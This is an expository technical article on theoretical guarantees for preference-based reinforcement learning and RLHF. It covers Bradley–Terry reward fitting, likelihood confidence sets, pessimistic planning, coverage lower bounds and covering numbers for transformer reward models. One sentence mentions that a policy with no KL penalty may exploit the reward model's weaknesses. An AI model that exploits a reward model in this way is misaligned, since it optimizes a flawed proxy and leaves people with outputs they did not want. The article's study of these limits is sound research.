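# Guarantees for preference-based reinforcement learning with general and neural reward classes

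## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what a guarantee promises

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train a system to act well when nobody can write down a numerical measure of success. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In the preference-based version, a person picks the better of two attempts, and the algorithm must infer what the person values from many such choices. Researchers have used the approach in robotics and game playing. It also became a standard stage in training large language models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

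As the practice has developed, researchers have proved theorems that bound how many comparisons an algorithm needs, or how much reward it loses while learning. These theorems hold under stated assumptions. They don't establish whether those assumptions, or the resulting bounds, fit the neural networks that companies train.

### From choices to a reward

For a language model, the loop starts when the model produces two responses to a prompt. A person marks one as better, and the prompt, the winner and the loser go into a dataset. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on several models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

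A learning algorithm uses many such records to fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that scores response y to prompt x. A second algorithm then adjusts the policy (the rule that assigns probabilities to responses) to make high-scoring responses more likely. In robotics and games, states replace prompts, and the person compares trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The policy step usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from a reference policy. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from where it started and exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

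The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, the person is equally likely to prefer either. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that the person perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the logistic form follows exactly.

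Write y⁺ᵢ for the response the person chose in the i-th comparison and y⁻ᵢ for the other one. The log-likelihood of a candidate reward r on N comparisons is

L(r) = Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, y⁺ᵢ) − r(xᵢ, y⁻ᵢ)),

and maximum likelihood picks the r that makes L(r) largest. A term is close to zero when r puts the chosen response far above the rejected one, and strongly negative when r confidently ranks them the wrong way round. This is logistic regression on reward differences.

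Because L(r) depends only on differences in reward, the data carry information only about those differences. If we add an amount b(x) that depends only on the prompt to every reward, it cancels inside σ, so the old and new rewards fit every possible dataset equally well. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that this shift also leaves the optimal KL-penalized policy unchanged. That policy gives y a probability proportional to the reference probability times exp(r(x, y)/τ), and the extra factor exp(b(x)/τ) cancels on normalization. The ambiguity therefore doesn't affect the choice among responses to one prompt, but it does mean that a score can't be read as an absolute grade or compared across prompts. The data do constrain the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward would change a predicted 73% preference to 88%.

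Zeng and colleagues handle the free constant by fixing the reward of one reference action, which makes the maximum-likelihood reward unique. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) instead subtracts the average reward under a reference distribution from each policy's value, because its data determine only the differences in reward between trajectories.

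### Offline and online learning

In the offline setting, the learner has a fixed set of comparisons and cannot ask for more. The measure of success is suboptimality, J(π_target) − J(π̂), where J is a policy's average true reward, π̂ is the policy the algorithm returns, and π_target is the policy we compare it against, possibly the best one.

In the online setting, the learner decides what to compare. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) studies K episodes, in each of which the learner picks two policies, runs both, and receives one bit recording which trajectory the person preferred. Poor choices count against the learner as they happen, so the measure is regret, the total shortfall over all episodes. The paper defines a policy's shortfall as the probability that the best policy beats it, minus one half. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) also defines regret in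 reward units, and shows that the two versions agree up to constant factors when features and parameters have length at most one. Regret that grows in proportion to K means the learner never improves. If it grows like √K, the average shortfall per episode shrinks like 1/√K, so four times as many episodes halve it.

The one-step case is the dueling bandit, in which the learner picks two options and sees which one wins, and its choices don't affect what comes next. Language-model training mostly has the same structure, with a prompt added. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit.

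The quantity a theorem bounds also matters. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) count interactions with the environment separately from questions to the person. Their algorithm asks for a comparison only when the rewards still under consideration assign different values to a trajectory, so the number of comparisons depends on how hard the reward is to learn and does not grow with the length of training.

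### Realizability, and a class of 1,000 rewards

No algorithm can learn an arbitrary reward from limited data. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) cites the no-free-lunch theorem, under which the number of examples must grow with the number of possible inputs unless we make assumptions. We can avoid this by searching only within a reward class, such as all functions that one network architecture can express, and assuming that the true reward r⋆ lies in that class. Nearly every guarantee in the field depends on some form of this assumption, which is called realizability.

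Realizability means that a fixed reward generates the person's choices through the Bradley–Terry formula and that the architecture can express that reward. The first claim fails if, for example, people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lee and colleagues weaken the second claim in a related problem, where the learner sees numerical rewards and regresses on their differences. There, the class only has to contain the true reward up to a prompt-dependent shift, because the shift cancels in the differences.

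Suppose now that the class holds 1,000 candidate rewards, one of them true. Each candidate predicts a probability for every comparison. For a comparison with true probability p and predicted probability q, the squared Hellinger distance is

(√p − √q)² + (√(1−p) − √(1−q))²,

which is zero when the two agree and never more than 2. Let h be the average of this distance over the kind of comparisons in the data, for one wrong candidate. That candidate can beat the truth on likelihood only by luck, and a short calculation limits the luck. For one comparison, the expected square root of the likelihood ratio (wrong candidate over truth) is 1 − h/2. For N independent comparisons it is (1 − h/2)^N, which is at most exp(−Nh/2). By Markov's inequality, the probability that the wrong candidate fits at least as well as the truth is no larger than that.

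The union bound finishes the argument. The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. With 999 wrong candidates, all at distance h or more, the chance that any of them matches or beats the truth is at most 999 · exp(−Nh/2). Pushing this below 5% takes

N ≥ (2/h) · log(999/0.05) ≈ 19.8/h

comparisons. If the true preference is 70% and the wrong candidates all predict 50%, h is about 0.042 and N comes to about 470. A million candidates would need about 800 comparisons and a billion about 1,120. Each thousandfold enlargement of the class costs the same 330 or so extra comparisons, which is what it means for N to grow with the logarithm of the class.

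*A Fast Convergence Theory for Offline Decision Making* (2024) contains the general version, which also covers candidates close to the truth. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood reward has h ≤ 2 log(M/δ)/N, where M is the number of candidates.

### The three factors in a typical bound

The example shows how well the winning reward predicts new comparisons of the same kind as the old ones. That accuracy does not guarantee a good policy, because optimization favors high-scoring responses, which may be rare in the data. Zhu and colleagues construct problems with a linear reward in which the policy that maximizes the maximum-likelihood reward has an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1, however many comparisons are used. On the same problems, the suboptimality of a cautious variant, which discounts responses that are rare in the data, shrinks like √(d/n), where d is the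 number of features and n is the number of comparisons.

A typical bound therefore combines the size of the class with the difficulty of extrapolating or exploring, and sets both against the number of comparisons. The offline theorem of Zhan and colleagues has the form

suboptimality ≤ κ · C · √(c · log(B/δ) / N),

and the part of the online theorem of Chen and colleagues that concerns preferences has the form

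regret ≲ √(D · K · log(A/δ)),

up to logarithmic factors, with a second term of similar shape for learning how the environment behaves.

| Factor | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the class | B, a bracketing number | A, a covering number |
| Extrapolation or exploration | C, a coverage coefficient | D, the eluder dimension |
| Comparisons | N, fixed in advance | K, one per episode |

When a class is infinite, a covering or bracketing number replaces the count of 1,000. A covering number is the number of functions needed to approximate all the others, and a bracketing number is the number of pairs of functions needed to enclose them. The coverage coefficient grows as the target policy differs more from what the data contain. The eluder dimension measures how long a learner can keep encountering inputs on which reward functions that agreed on earlier inputs disagree. For very wide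 networks, analyses based on the neural tangent kernel use an effective dimension to measure how hard it is to explore. The multiplier κ depends on the range of the rewards and the flatness of the logistic curve, and c is a constant.

### From tables to transformers

Early guarantees applied to small environments. Pacchiano and colleagues assume a finite set of states and a score that is linear in known features, and their regret bound grows with the number of states when the environment's dynamics are unknown. Text has far too many states for such a bound to be useful. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size that Zeng and colleagues report for Llama 3, there are more than 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Chen and colleagues made this objection to the tabular results in 2022, and their own bound for general function classes does not explicitly depend on the number of states or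 actions.

A linear reward r(x, y) is a weighted sum of d known features, so the size of the reward class depends only on d. Under this assumption, Zhu and colleagues bound the typical error in reward differences, across the comparisons in the data, by a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n). They have in mind features from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 such features for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, the square root is about 0.2 before multiplying by the constant, which is small enough to be usable.

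Most reward models used in practice are not linear in this sense. Their builders take a pre-trained transformer, replace its output layer with one that produces a single score, and train all the weights together, so the features change with the data. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT's features can be trained further during reward learning, and say they hold them fixed for simplicity. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) still assumes a linear, realizable reward.

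When training also updates the features, the reward class includes every reward function the transformer can express, and it has billions of adjustable parameters instead of the few thousand in the linear theory. Existing theory for deep networks does not directly apply either. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that earlier results on logistic regression with deep networks allow an arbitrary probability for each input, whereas a reward model has to pass both responses through the same network and compare their scores.

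### When a bound is vacuous

A bound is vacuous if it is no better than what holds without any data. For example, a network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can express at most 2^(16 billion) functions, so its class is finite and the union bound argument above applies, assuming realizability. The logarithm of that count is about 11 billion. With 100,000 comparisons, the theorem guarantees a squared Hellinger distance below roughly 220,000, which is vacuous because that distance cannot exceed 2.

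Other measures have their own trivial level. The trivial level for the accuracy of predicted preferences is 50%, which a coin flip achieves. In the units Chen and colleagues use, each episode adds at most 1 to the regret, so regret over K episodes cannot exceed K. A bound of √(D · K · log A) is therefore informative only once K is larger than D · log A.

Researchers use "non-vacuous" in two senses. Zhan and colleagues call their guarantee non-vacuous as long as the coverage coefficient is finite, meaning that enough data would drive the error to zero. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use the term for bounds that give informative numerical values for actual models. They observe that classic complexity measures scale with the parameter count and often give trivial bounds for modern language models. Their bounds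 exceed the base model's accuracy by 9–51% and come within 6–11% of the trained model's measured accuracy. However, these bounds apply to tasks with automatically checkable answers, not human preferences, and they depend on compressing the weight changes made in training to as little as one trainable number.

For an already trained reward model, the numerical sense is the relevant one. Many preference bounds cannot be tested this way because they leave constants such as c unspecified.

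Theory can still be useful when its numerical guarantees have little practical value. Foster and Rakhlin point to SquareCB, an exploration method for contextual bandits that came out of this kind of analysis and that companies now use. The failure result of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao likewise gives a reason to distrust high scores on rarely compared responses, whatever the constants are.

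## From the size of a reward class to a set of plausible rewards

In the argument for 1,000 candidate rewards, we added up 999 small probabilities. A reward with even one adjustable weight gives infinitely many candidates, which makes that sum useless. But most of those candidates are nearly identical to one another, so we can count groups of similar rewards instead.

### Covers and brackets

Consider the rewards θ · φ(y), where the weight θ is a single number between −1 and 1 and the feature φ differs by at most 1 between any two responses. The predicted probability of preferring one response to the other is σ(θz), where z is the difference in their features. The logistic function σ has a slope of at most 1/4, so changing θ by 0.04 changes each predicted probability by at most 0.01. Twenty-five values of θ, spaced 0.08 apart, are therefore enough to approximate the predictions of every reward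 in the class to within 0.01.

Those 25 functions form a cover. An ε-cover of a class is a list of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of some function on the list at every input. The covering number N_cov(ε) is the length of the shortest such list. If we draw the functions as curves and put a tube of half-width ε around each listed curve, every curve in the class stays inside at least one tube. Halving ε in the example doubles the count to 50. With d weights, the count grows exponentially in d, so its logarithm grows linearly in d.

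On a given pair of responses, reward r gives answer o probability P_r(o), where o = 1 if the person prefers one response and o = 0 if they prefer the other. Zhan and colleagues define an ε-bracket as two functions g ≤ f whose gaps on the two answers add up to at most ε on every pair. The bracket contains r if g ≤ P_r ≤ f for both answers on every pair. The bracketing number N_br(ε) is the smallest number of ε-brackets that together contain every reward in the class. The functions g and f don't have to be probability distributions, and the two values of f on a pair can add up to as much as 1 + ε.

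Likelihood arguments need the ceiling because the logarithm is unbounded near zero, so two rewards can give an answer similar probabilities but very different log-likelihoods. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 differ by less than 0.01, but each occurrence of the answer multiplies the ratio of the two likelihoods by 100. If the smaller probability were zero, a single occurrence would make the difference in log-likelihood infinite. The ceiling f gives a bound from one side. Since P_r(o) ≤ f(o) for every answer o, no reward in the bracket can have a higher likelihood than f on any dataset.

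Other papers avoid the problem in different ways. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) uses covering numbers to analyse likelihood fits to expert demonstrations, and assumes that every policy in the class gives each action at least some fixed probability. Chen and colleagues fit preference probabilities by least squares. The error on one comparison then cannot exceed 1, so a plain cover is enough.

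For binary preferences, the choice between bracketing and covering numbers matters little. If a function is within ε/4 of P_r, we can add ε/4 to its value on both answers to get the ceiling of a bracket and subtract ε/4 to get the floor. The gap is ε/2 on each answer and ε in total, so N_br(ε) ≤ N_cov(ε/4). The reverse inequality also holds. Because the two probabilities sum to 1, a bracket of total width ε confines P_r(1) to an interval no wider than ε/2, and the midpoint of that interval is within ε/4 of P_r(1) for every reward r in the bracket. With many possible answers, such as the next token in a text, widening the bracket by the same amount on every answer would make its total width far larger.

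### The likelihood confidence set

Fix one ceiling f and N independent comparisons with answers o₁, …, o_N. Let r⋆ be the true reward, and consider the likelihood ratio

Λ(f) = ∏ₙ f(oₙ) / P_{r⋆}(oₙ),

where both functions also depend on the n-th pair. Answer o occurs with probability P_{r⋆}(o), which cancels the denominator, so the mean of each factor is f(0) + f(1). With brackets of width 1/N, that is at most 1 + 1/N. Independence lets us multiply the means, which gives

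E[Λ(f)] ≤ (1 + 1/N)^N ≤ e.

Λ(f) is the exponential of a difference in log-likelihood, so this bound on its mean (an exponential moment) limits how often the difference can be large. By Markov's inequality, the probability that Λ(f) exceeds e · N_br(1/N)/δ is at most δ/N_br(1/N). There are N_br(1/N) ceilings, so by the union bound the chance that any of them exceeds this level is at most δ. Every reward lies under some ceiling. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

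L(r) − L(r⋆) ≤ 1 + log(N_br(1/N)/δ) for every r in the class at once.

This includes the maximum-likelihood reward r̂. The truth can therefore fall short of the best fit by no more than the right-hand side, and we can define the likelihood confidence set as

R(D) = { r in the class : L(r) ≥ L(r̂) − ζ }, with radius ζ = 1 + log(N_br(1/N)/δ).

If r⋆ is in the class, it is in this set with probability at least 1 − δ. Zhan and colleagues write the radius as an unspecified constant times log(N_br(1/N)/δ). In a finite class, we can give each candidate its own bracket of zero width, which removes the additive 1 from the radius and leaves ζ = log(number of candidates/δ). With 1,000 candidates and δ = 5%, ζ is about 9.9, so the set keeps every candidate whose likelihood is at least 1/20,000 of the maximum.

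### From a good fit to accurate reward differences

The set would be of little use if it also contained rewards far from the truth. To rule them out, we go back to the square root of the likelihood ratio, whose mean for a wrong candidate at squared Hellinger distance h is at most exp(−Nh/2). Applying Markov's inequality and the union bound to a class of M candidates gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

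N · h(r) ≤ L(r⋆) − L(r) + 2 log(M/δ) for every candidate r.

Every reward r in the confidence set satisfies L(r⋆) − L(r) ≤ ζ, because L(r⋆) cannot exceed L(r̂). The squared difference between two preference probabilities is at most their squared Hellinger distance. If we allow each of the two events a failure probability of δ/2, every reward in the set has an average squared error in predicted preference of at most 3 log(2M/δ)/N. With 1,000 candidates, δ = 5% and 10,000 comparisons, the root-mean-square error is at most 5.6 percentage points. For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues take the corresponding bound, c · log(N_br(1/N)/δ)/N, from earlier work. They do not specify the constant c.

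A planner needs rewards, not probabilities, and the conversion can be expensive. Where the logistic curve is flat, very different reward gaps produce almost the same preference. Preferences of 99.9% and 99.99% are less than a tenth of a point apart, but they correspond to reward gaps of 6.9 and 9.2. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the slope of the curve over possible gaps is smallest at r_max. Let κ be the reciprocal of that smallest slope. By the mean value theorem, an error in probability becomes an error at most κ times as large in reward difference, so for every r in the set

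average of [(r(τ₁) − r(τ₀)) − (r⋆(τ₁) − r⋆(τ₀))]² ≤ c · κ² · log(N_br(1/N)/δ) / N.

Here τ₀ and τ₁ are the two trajectories (or responses) in a comparison.

For r_max = 1, κ is about 5.1, and the 5.6 points above become an error of 0.29 in reward difference. For r_max = 5, κ is about 150, and the same 5.6 points become an error of 8.5, when the largest possible error is 10. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) gives a κ above 22,000 for rewards between −5 and 5. In the paper's online regret bound, κ appears only in a lower-order term.

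Long tasks make this worse. If each of H steps can earn a reward of 1, r_max is H and κ grows like e^H. Zhan and colleagues avoid this in a variant where people compare single actions. There κ depends on how much one action can change the reward when all later actions are optimal, which can be far less than the total reward. The variant also assumes that other actions are rarely close in value to the best one.

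### Planning against the least favourable reward

FREEHAND, the offline algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, takes four inputs: the comparisons, the radius ζ, a reference distribution μ_ref over trajectories, and the transition probabilities of the environment. It fits r̂ by maximum likelihood, forms the set R(D), and returns

π̂ = argmax over π of min over r in R(D) of { J(π; r) − E_{τ∼μ_ref}[r(τ)] },

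where J(π; r) is the average reward of policy π under r. For each policy, the inner minimum finds the plausible reward that makes the policy look worst relative to the reference. The reference term cancels the free constant in the reward. The authors recommend using one of the two distributions that generated the data as μ_ref. The policy may depend on the whole history, because the reward may score a trajectory as a whole instead of adding up scores for its steps. When the transition probabilities are unknown, a second version builds likelihood confidence sets for them too, which adds another term to the bound.

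For a candidate r, let e_r(τ⁰, τ¹) be the true reward difference between two trajectories minus the difference under r. The coverage coefficient, which the paper calls a concentrability coefficient, is

C = max{ 0, sup over r of E_{τ⁰∼π_target, τ¹∼μ_ref}[e_r] / √(E_data[e_r²]) }.

It compares the error that matters for the target policy with the error that the comparisons control. If rewards in the class lie between 0 and r_max and r⋆ is among them, the offline bound given earlier holds with probability at least 1 − δ, with N_br(1/N) as its bracketing number:

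J(π_target) − J(π̂) ≤ C · κ · √(c · log(N_br(1/N)/δ) / N).

The proof shows why only π_target needs coverage. Let V_r(π) be the quantity in braces in the definition of π̂. Since r⋆ is in the set, V_{r⋆}(π̂) is at least the worst case of V_r(π̂) over the set. That is at least the worst case for π_target, because π̂ has the best worst case of all policies. The shortfall is therefore at most the gap between V_{r⋆}(π_target) and the worst case for π_target. This bound depends only on errors about π_target, even though π̂ depends on the data and could have been almost any policy.

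*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the same point with options whose average rewards we estimate from unequal numbers of samples. Suppose option A has an estimated value of 1.0, give or take 0.1, and option B has an estimated value of 2.0, give or take 3. If we pick the option with the higher estimate, we get B, which could be worth −1. If we instead pick the one with the higher lower bound, we get A. Even with more options to choose from, the one with the highest lower bound is worth at least 0.9, and A is worth at most 1.1, so our choice can't be more than 0.2 worse than A. This method may miss an excellent B, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to targets that the data cover badly.

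Methods that use only one fitted reward lack this protection. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) fit a reward once and pass it to any offline algorithm. Their main bound depends on the worst coverage over all policies the algorithm might return, though they note that pessimism can make it depend on the coverage of just one policy.

C is zero when the target is the reference policy itself, so π̂ is at least as good as the reference whenever r⋆ is in the set, however few comparisons there are. If μ_ref equals one of the data distributions, C is at most √C_tr, where C_tr is the largest ratio between the probability the target policy gives a trajectory and the probability the other data distribution gives it. C can be much smaller than √C_tr when the reward class is restricted. In the linear case, it depends only on how the average feature difference between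 target and reference compares with the spread of feature differences in the data.

### What the lower bounds show

C_tr can be very large. If the target policy is twice as likely as the data policy to take each action in a 20-step trajectory, the ratio for the whole trajectory is about a million. Theory for ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a reward at every step, usually relies on the per-step ratio C_st, which is only 2 in this example. Zhan and colleagues prove that C_st is not enough for comparisons of whole trajectories, even when the reward is a sum over steps.

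A two-step version of their construction has one state and two actions, a and b. Half the recorded trajectories are ab and half are ba. Under one possible reward function, a gives a reward of 1 at each step and b gives 0. Under the other, these rewards are swapped. Every recorded trajectory has a total reward of 1 under both functions, so each comparison is equally likely to favor either trajectory, and no amount of data can show which function is correct. But the best policy is aa under the first function and bb under the second, each with a total reward of 2, and any policy falls short of the best by at least 1 under one of the two functions. Each action appears half the time at each step, so C_st is 2, but C_tr is infinite because neither aa nor bb is in the data.

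Their other lower bound is that, for large N, every algorithm has an expected suboptimality of at least order √((C − 1)/N) on some problem whose data satisfy C_tr ≤ C. The upper bound therefore has nearly the best possible dependence on C_tr and N in the worst case.

Later work narrowed the gap by restricting how the data arise. In the two-step example, the second action is always the opposite of the first. A Markov policy, which looks only at the current state, cannot produce that pattern in a problem with one state. If it chose each action half the time, it would also produce aa and bb, and comparing them would reveal which world is real. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use an inequality that Jia and colleagues introduced for this situation. For data from a Markov policy and any error g that adds up over H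 steps,

(E_target[Σ g])² ≤ H · C_st · E_data[(Σ g)²].

If the estimated total reward is accurate on the recorded trajectories, it is therefore also accurate under the target policy, up to a factor of H · C_st instead of C_tr. The suboptimality bound for comparisons scales as H² · √(C_st/N), up to constants that depend on the preference model.

This requires the reward to be a sum over steps. Ren and Xie show that if a task succeeds only when every step does, a learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even if C_st is at most 2 and the learner sees each trajectory's outcome directly. So whether per-step coverage helps depends on how people judge trajectories. Zhan and colleagues defend whole-trajectory rewards by citing a suite of language benchmarks in which every metric scores the complete text.

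### Linear rewards with 10 and 1,000 features

For a linear reward with d features, where the weight vector has length at most B and the feature vectors have length at most R, Zhan and colleagues show that

log N_br(ε) ≲ d · log(BR/ε).

The proof covers the ball of possible weight vectors with a finite set of points. Two weight vectors at distance s give rewards that differ by at most R · s on any trajectory, and the number of points needed at spacing s grows like (B/s)^d.

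With B = R = 1, N = 100,000, ε = 1/N, δ = 5% and the unspecified constants set to 1, log(N_br(1/N)/δ) is about 118 for d = 10 and about 11,500 for d = 1,000. Dividing by N and taking the square root gives a typical error in predicted preference of 3.4 percentage points with 10 features and 34 points with 1,000. Rewards in this class lie between −1 and 1, so true preferences lie between 12% and 88%, and a model that always predicts 50% is never wrong by more than 38 points. With 1,000 features, 100,000 comparisons therefore barely improve on having no data. Reducing the error to 5 points would take about 44,000 comparisons with 10 features and 6.3 million with 1,000. Converted to reward differences, with κ about 9.5, the errors at 100,000 comparisons are 0.33 with 10 features and 3.2 with 1,000, and the largest possible error is 4.

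A more specialized analysis does better. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a confidence set for linear rewards with explicit constants, and *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) restates it for single choices. After K comparisons, the squared errors in reward difference on those comparisons sum to at most

κ · [log(1/δ) + d · log(max{e, 4eBL(K − 1)/d})],

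where L bounds the length of the feature vectors. With the same numbers as before, the typical error is about 0.11 for 10 features and a little over 0.8 for 1,000. Much of the improvement comes from κ, which multiplies the squared error once here and twice in the general argument. The general argument has the advantage of applying to any class whose brackets we can count, including transformers, where the count is far larger.

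### Where the argument breaks

The derivation uses realizability only to conclude that r⋆ is in R(D). If r⋆ is outside the class, the set contains only wrong rewards, and we can't detect this from the calculation. In the earlier example, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If each preference holds 70% of the time and we collect equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every comparison. As data accumulate, the set shrinks around that answer, and every prediction stays about 20 percentage points off.

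Some results allow a limited mismatch. In the imitation setting of *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, the class needs to contain only a smoothed version of the expert, which acts at random with a small probability m. This smoothing adds 18m/(1 − m) to the KL divergence from the expert, about 0.18 for m = 1%, and more data does not reduce that term unless m also shrinks. Ren and Xie allow approximation error in their value functions but still assume that the true reward is in the class.

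The product bound still holds when the learner uses earlier answers to choose the next pair, provided the person's new answer depends only on that pair. Each factor in Λ(f) then still has a mean of at most 1 + 1/N given the past. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of set with actively chosen comparisons of simulated trajectories. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the bracketing argument to language models, comparing a response from the current policy with one from a reference policy.

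Ben Yahmed and colleagues give a radius that is valid in every round at once:

5/2 + 60(2S + 1) · log(N_T · (e + log(1 + t))/δ),

where rewards lie between −S and S, t is the round, and N_T is a covering number. For S = 1, 1,000 candidates, δ = 5% and t = 10,000, this comes to about 2,200, compared with 9.9 in the simple calculation. For a finite class the smaller radius is also valid in every round, because Ville's inequality extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence of likelihood ratios. Adaptive choice does change what the accuracy bound means, however. The average error is now over the pairs the learner happened to choose, and the next pair may be quite different.

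Dependence between the answers themselves is more harmful. If each answer effectively appears ten times because it reflects the same annotator's opinion or a near-duplicate prompt, every log-likelihood difference is ten times what it would be with independent data. The radius must then be ten times larger to keep the true reward in the set, and 100,000 labels are only as informative as 10,000 independent ones.

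The derivation also assumes that r̂ is the exact maximizer, which nobody can verify for a neural network. Suppose training stops at a reward whose log-likelihood is g below the maximum. Measuring the radius from that reward enlarges the set, so it still contains the true reward, but the bound on the average squared error grows by g/N. Because g is summed over all comparisons, it can be large even when the average training loss is close to its minimum. With 100,000 comparisons, an average loss 0.01 above the minimum gives a g of 1,000, several times the 118 computed for 10 features. Regularization has a similar effect, and the imitation bound in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* includes a separate term for it.

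The planning step can instead produce a policy that is less cautious than the theorem requires, if the inner minimization misses the least favourable reward. Zhan and colleagues call this max-min problem computationally hard in general, and suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty on poor fit. Pace and colleagues state that their theory assumes no optimization error, and they treat the radius as a hyperparameter. If the radius is tuned for performance, the probability that the true reward is in the set is no longer known.

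## Covering numbers of transformer reward models

The radius of the confidence set depends on the reward class only through log N_br(1/n), where n is now the number of comparisons. For a linear reward, this logarithm grows with the number of features. It is harder to bound for a transformer reward model, because training can change every weight and the score depends on the weights through many layers.

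A transformer represents each token of the prompt and response as a vector of d numbers. Each of its L layers has an attention step and a feed-forward step. The attention step replaces every token's vector with a weighted average of transformed vectors from the whole text, and the feed-forward step transforms each vector separately. The reward is the inner product of a trained vector w with one of the last layer's output vectors.

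Covering the rewards is enough. If two reward functions differ by at most ε everywhere, their reward differences are within 2ε of each other and their predicted probabilities are within ε/2. A cover of the rewards at scale 1/(2n) therefore gives brackets of width 1/n.

### Counting parameters

Suppose the network has p weights, each between −M and M, and that moving every weight by at most s changes the reward by at most Λs on any input. Λ is a Lipschitz constant of the network. If we allow about MΛ/ε evenly spaced values for each weight, some network on the resulting grid is within ε of any network in the class, so

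log N_cov(ε) ≤ p · log(MΛ/ε), up to rounding.

The size of the weights and the sensitivity of the network appear only inside the logarithm. They still matter, because each layer can multiply the errors of the layers below it. Λ can then grow exponentially with depth, and log Λ in proportion to depth. *Learning Theory of Transformers* (2026) works out the constants for a two-layer network with P tokens and vectors of length D:

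log N_cov(η) ≤ p · log(1224256 · P⁴ · D²² · M²⁶ / η).

With 1,000 tokens, D = 4,096, M = 1 and η = 1/400,000, each weight adds about 240 to the bound on the log covering number. The earlier count for 16-bit weights gives a smaller bound of about 11 per weight, however sensitive the network is.

### Counting by norms

Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, argue that bounds based on parameter counts can be vacuous for networks with more weights than data. Such bounds also improve little if training favors small weights. A norm-based bound has the size of the weights outside the logarithm and the matrix dimensions inside it, the reverse of a parameter-based bound. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, derived a norm-based bound for transformers by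 covering each linear map and tracking how the errors spread.

For a single map x ↦ Wx, the cover that Trauger and Tewari use is the easiest to follow. Suppose W is a d × d matrix whose entries have absolute values adding up to at most B. We can write W as a weighted average of very simple matrices, each of which is either zero or has a single nonzero entry, B or −B. There are 2d² + 1 of these. Draw s of them at random, using the weights as probabilities, and average the draws. The expected squared error, summed over all entries, is at most B²/s, so at least one set of draws has an error no larger than B/√s. For inputs of length at most 1, s = B²/ε² draws are enough to get every output within ε. The number of possible sets of draws is at most (2d² + 1)^s, which gives

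log N_cov(ε) ≤ (B²/ε²) · log(2d² + 1).

The attention step then computes a score for each token from a query-key matrix, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and averages the tokens' value vectors using those weights. Edelman and colleagues use the fact that if every score changes by at most η, the softmax weights change by at most 2η in total, no matter how many tokens there are. The average then moves by at most 2η times the length of the longest value vector. If we instead added up the score errors over tokens, the bound would grow with the length of the text.

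To cover both the query-key matrix and the value matrix, we split the allowed error ε between them. If their log covering numbers are a²/ε² and b²/ε² when each gets all of ε, the best split gives (a^(2/3) + b^(2/3))³/ε² for the pair.

Stacking layers is the expensive part. In the version of the theorem that Trauger and Tewari give, an error e in the vectors entering a layer can leave it as large as

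L_σ · b_c · b_v · (1 + 4b_qk) · e,

where b_c, b_v and b_qk are the spectral norms (largest singular values) of the feed-forward, value and query-key matrices, and L_σ is the steepest slope of the activation function. The 4 arises because a score multiplies two token vectors, both of which may be wrong, and softmax can double the resulting error.

If all these norms equal 1, the factor is 5 per layer. In a 32-layer network, an error in the first layer can then grow by a factor of 5³¹, about 5 × 10²¹, so the first layer's cover must be finer by the same factor. Since the log covering number grows with the inverse square of the scale, it increases by a factor of about 2 × 10⁴³. Edelman and colleagues say that spectral norms of at most 1 avoid exponential growth in depth. With the per-layer factor above, however, avoiding it would require b_c · b_v to be at most 1/5 when b_qk and L_σ are 1.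 Trained networks may amplify errors far less than this, but the bound must allow for the worst case.

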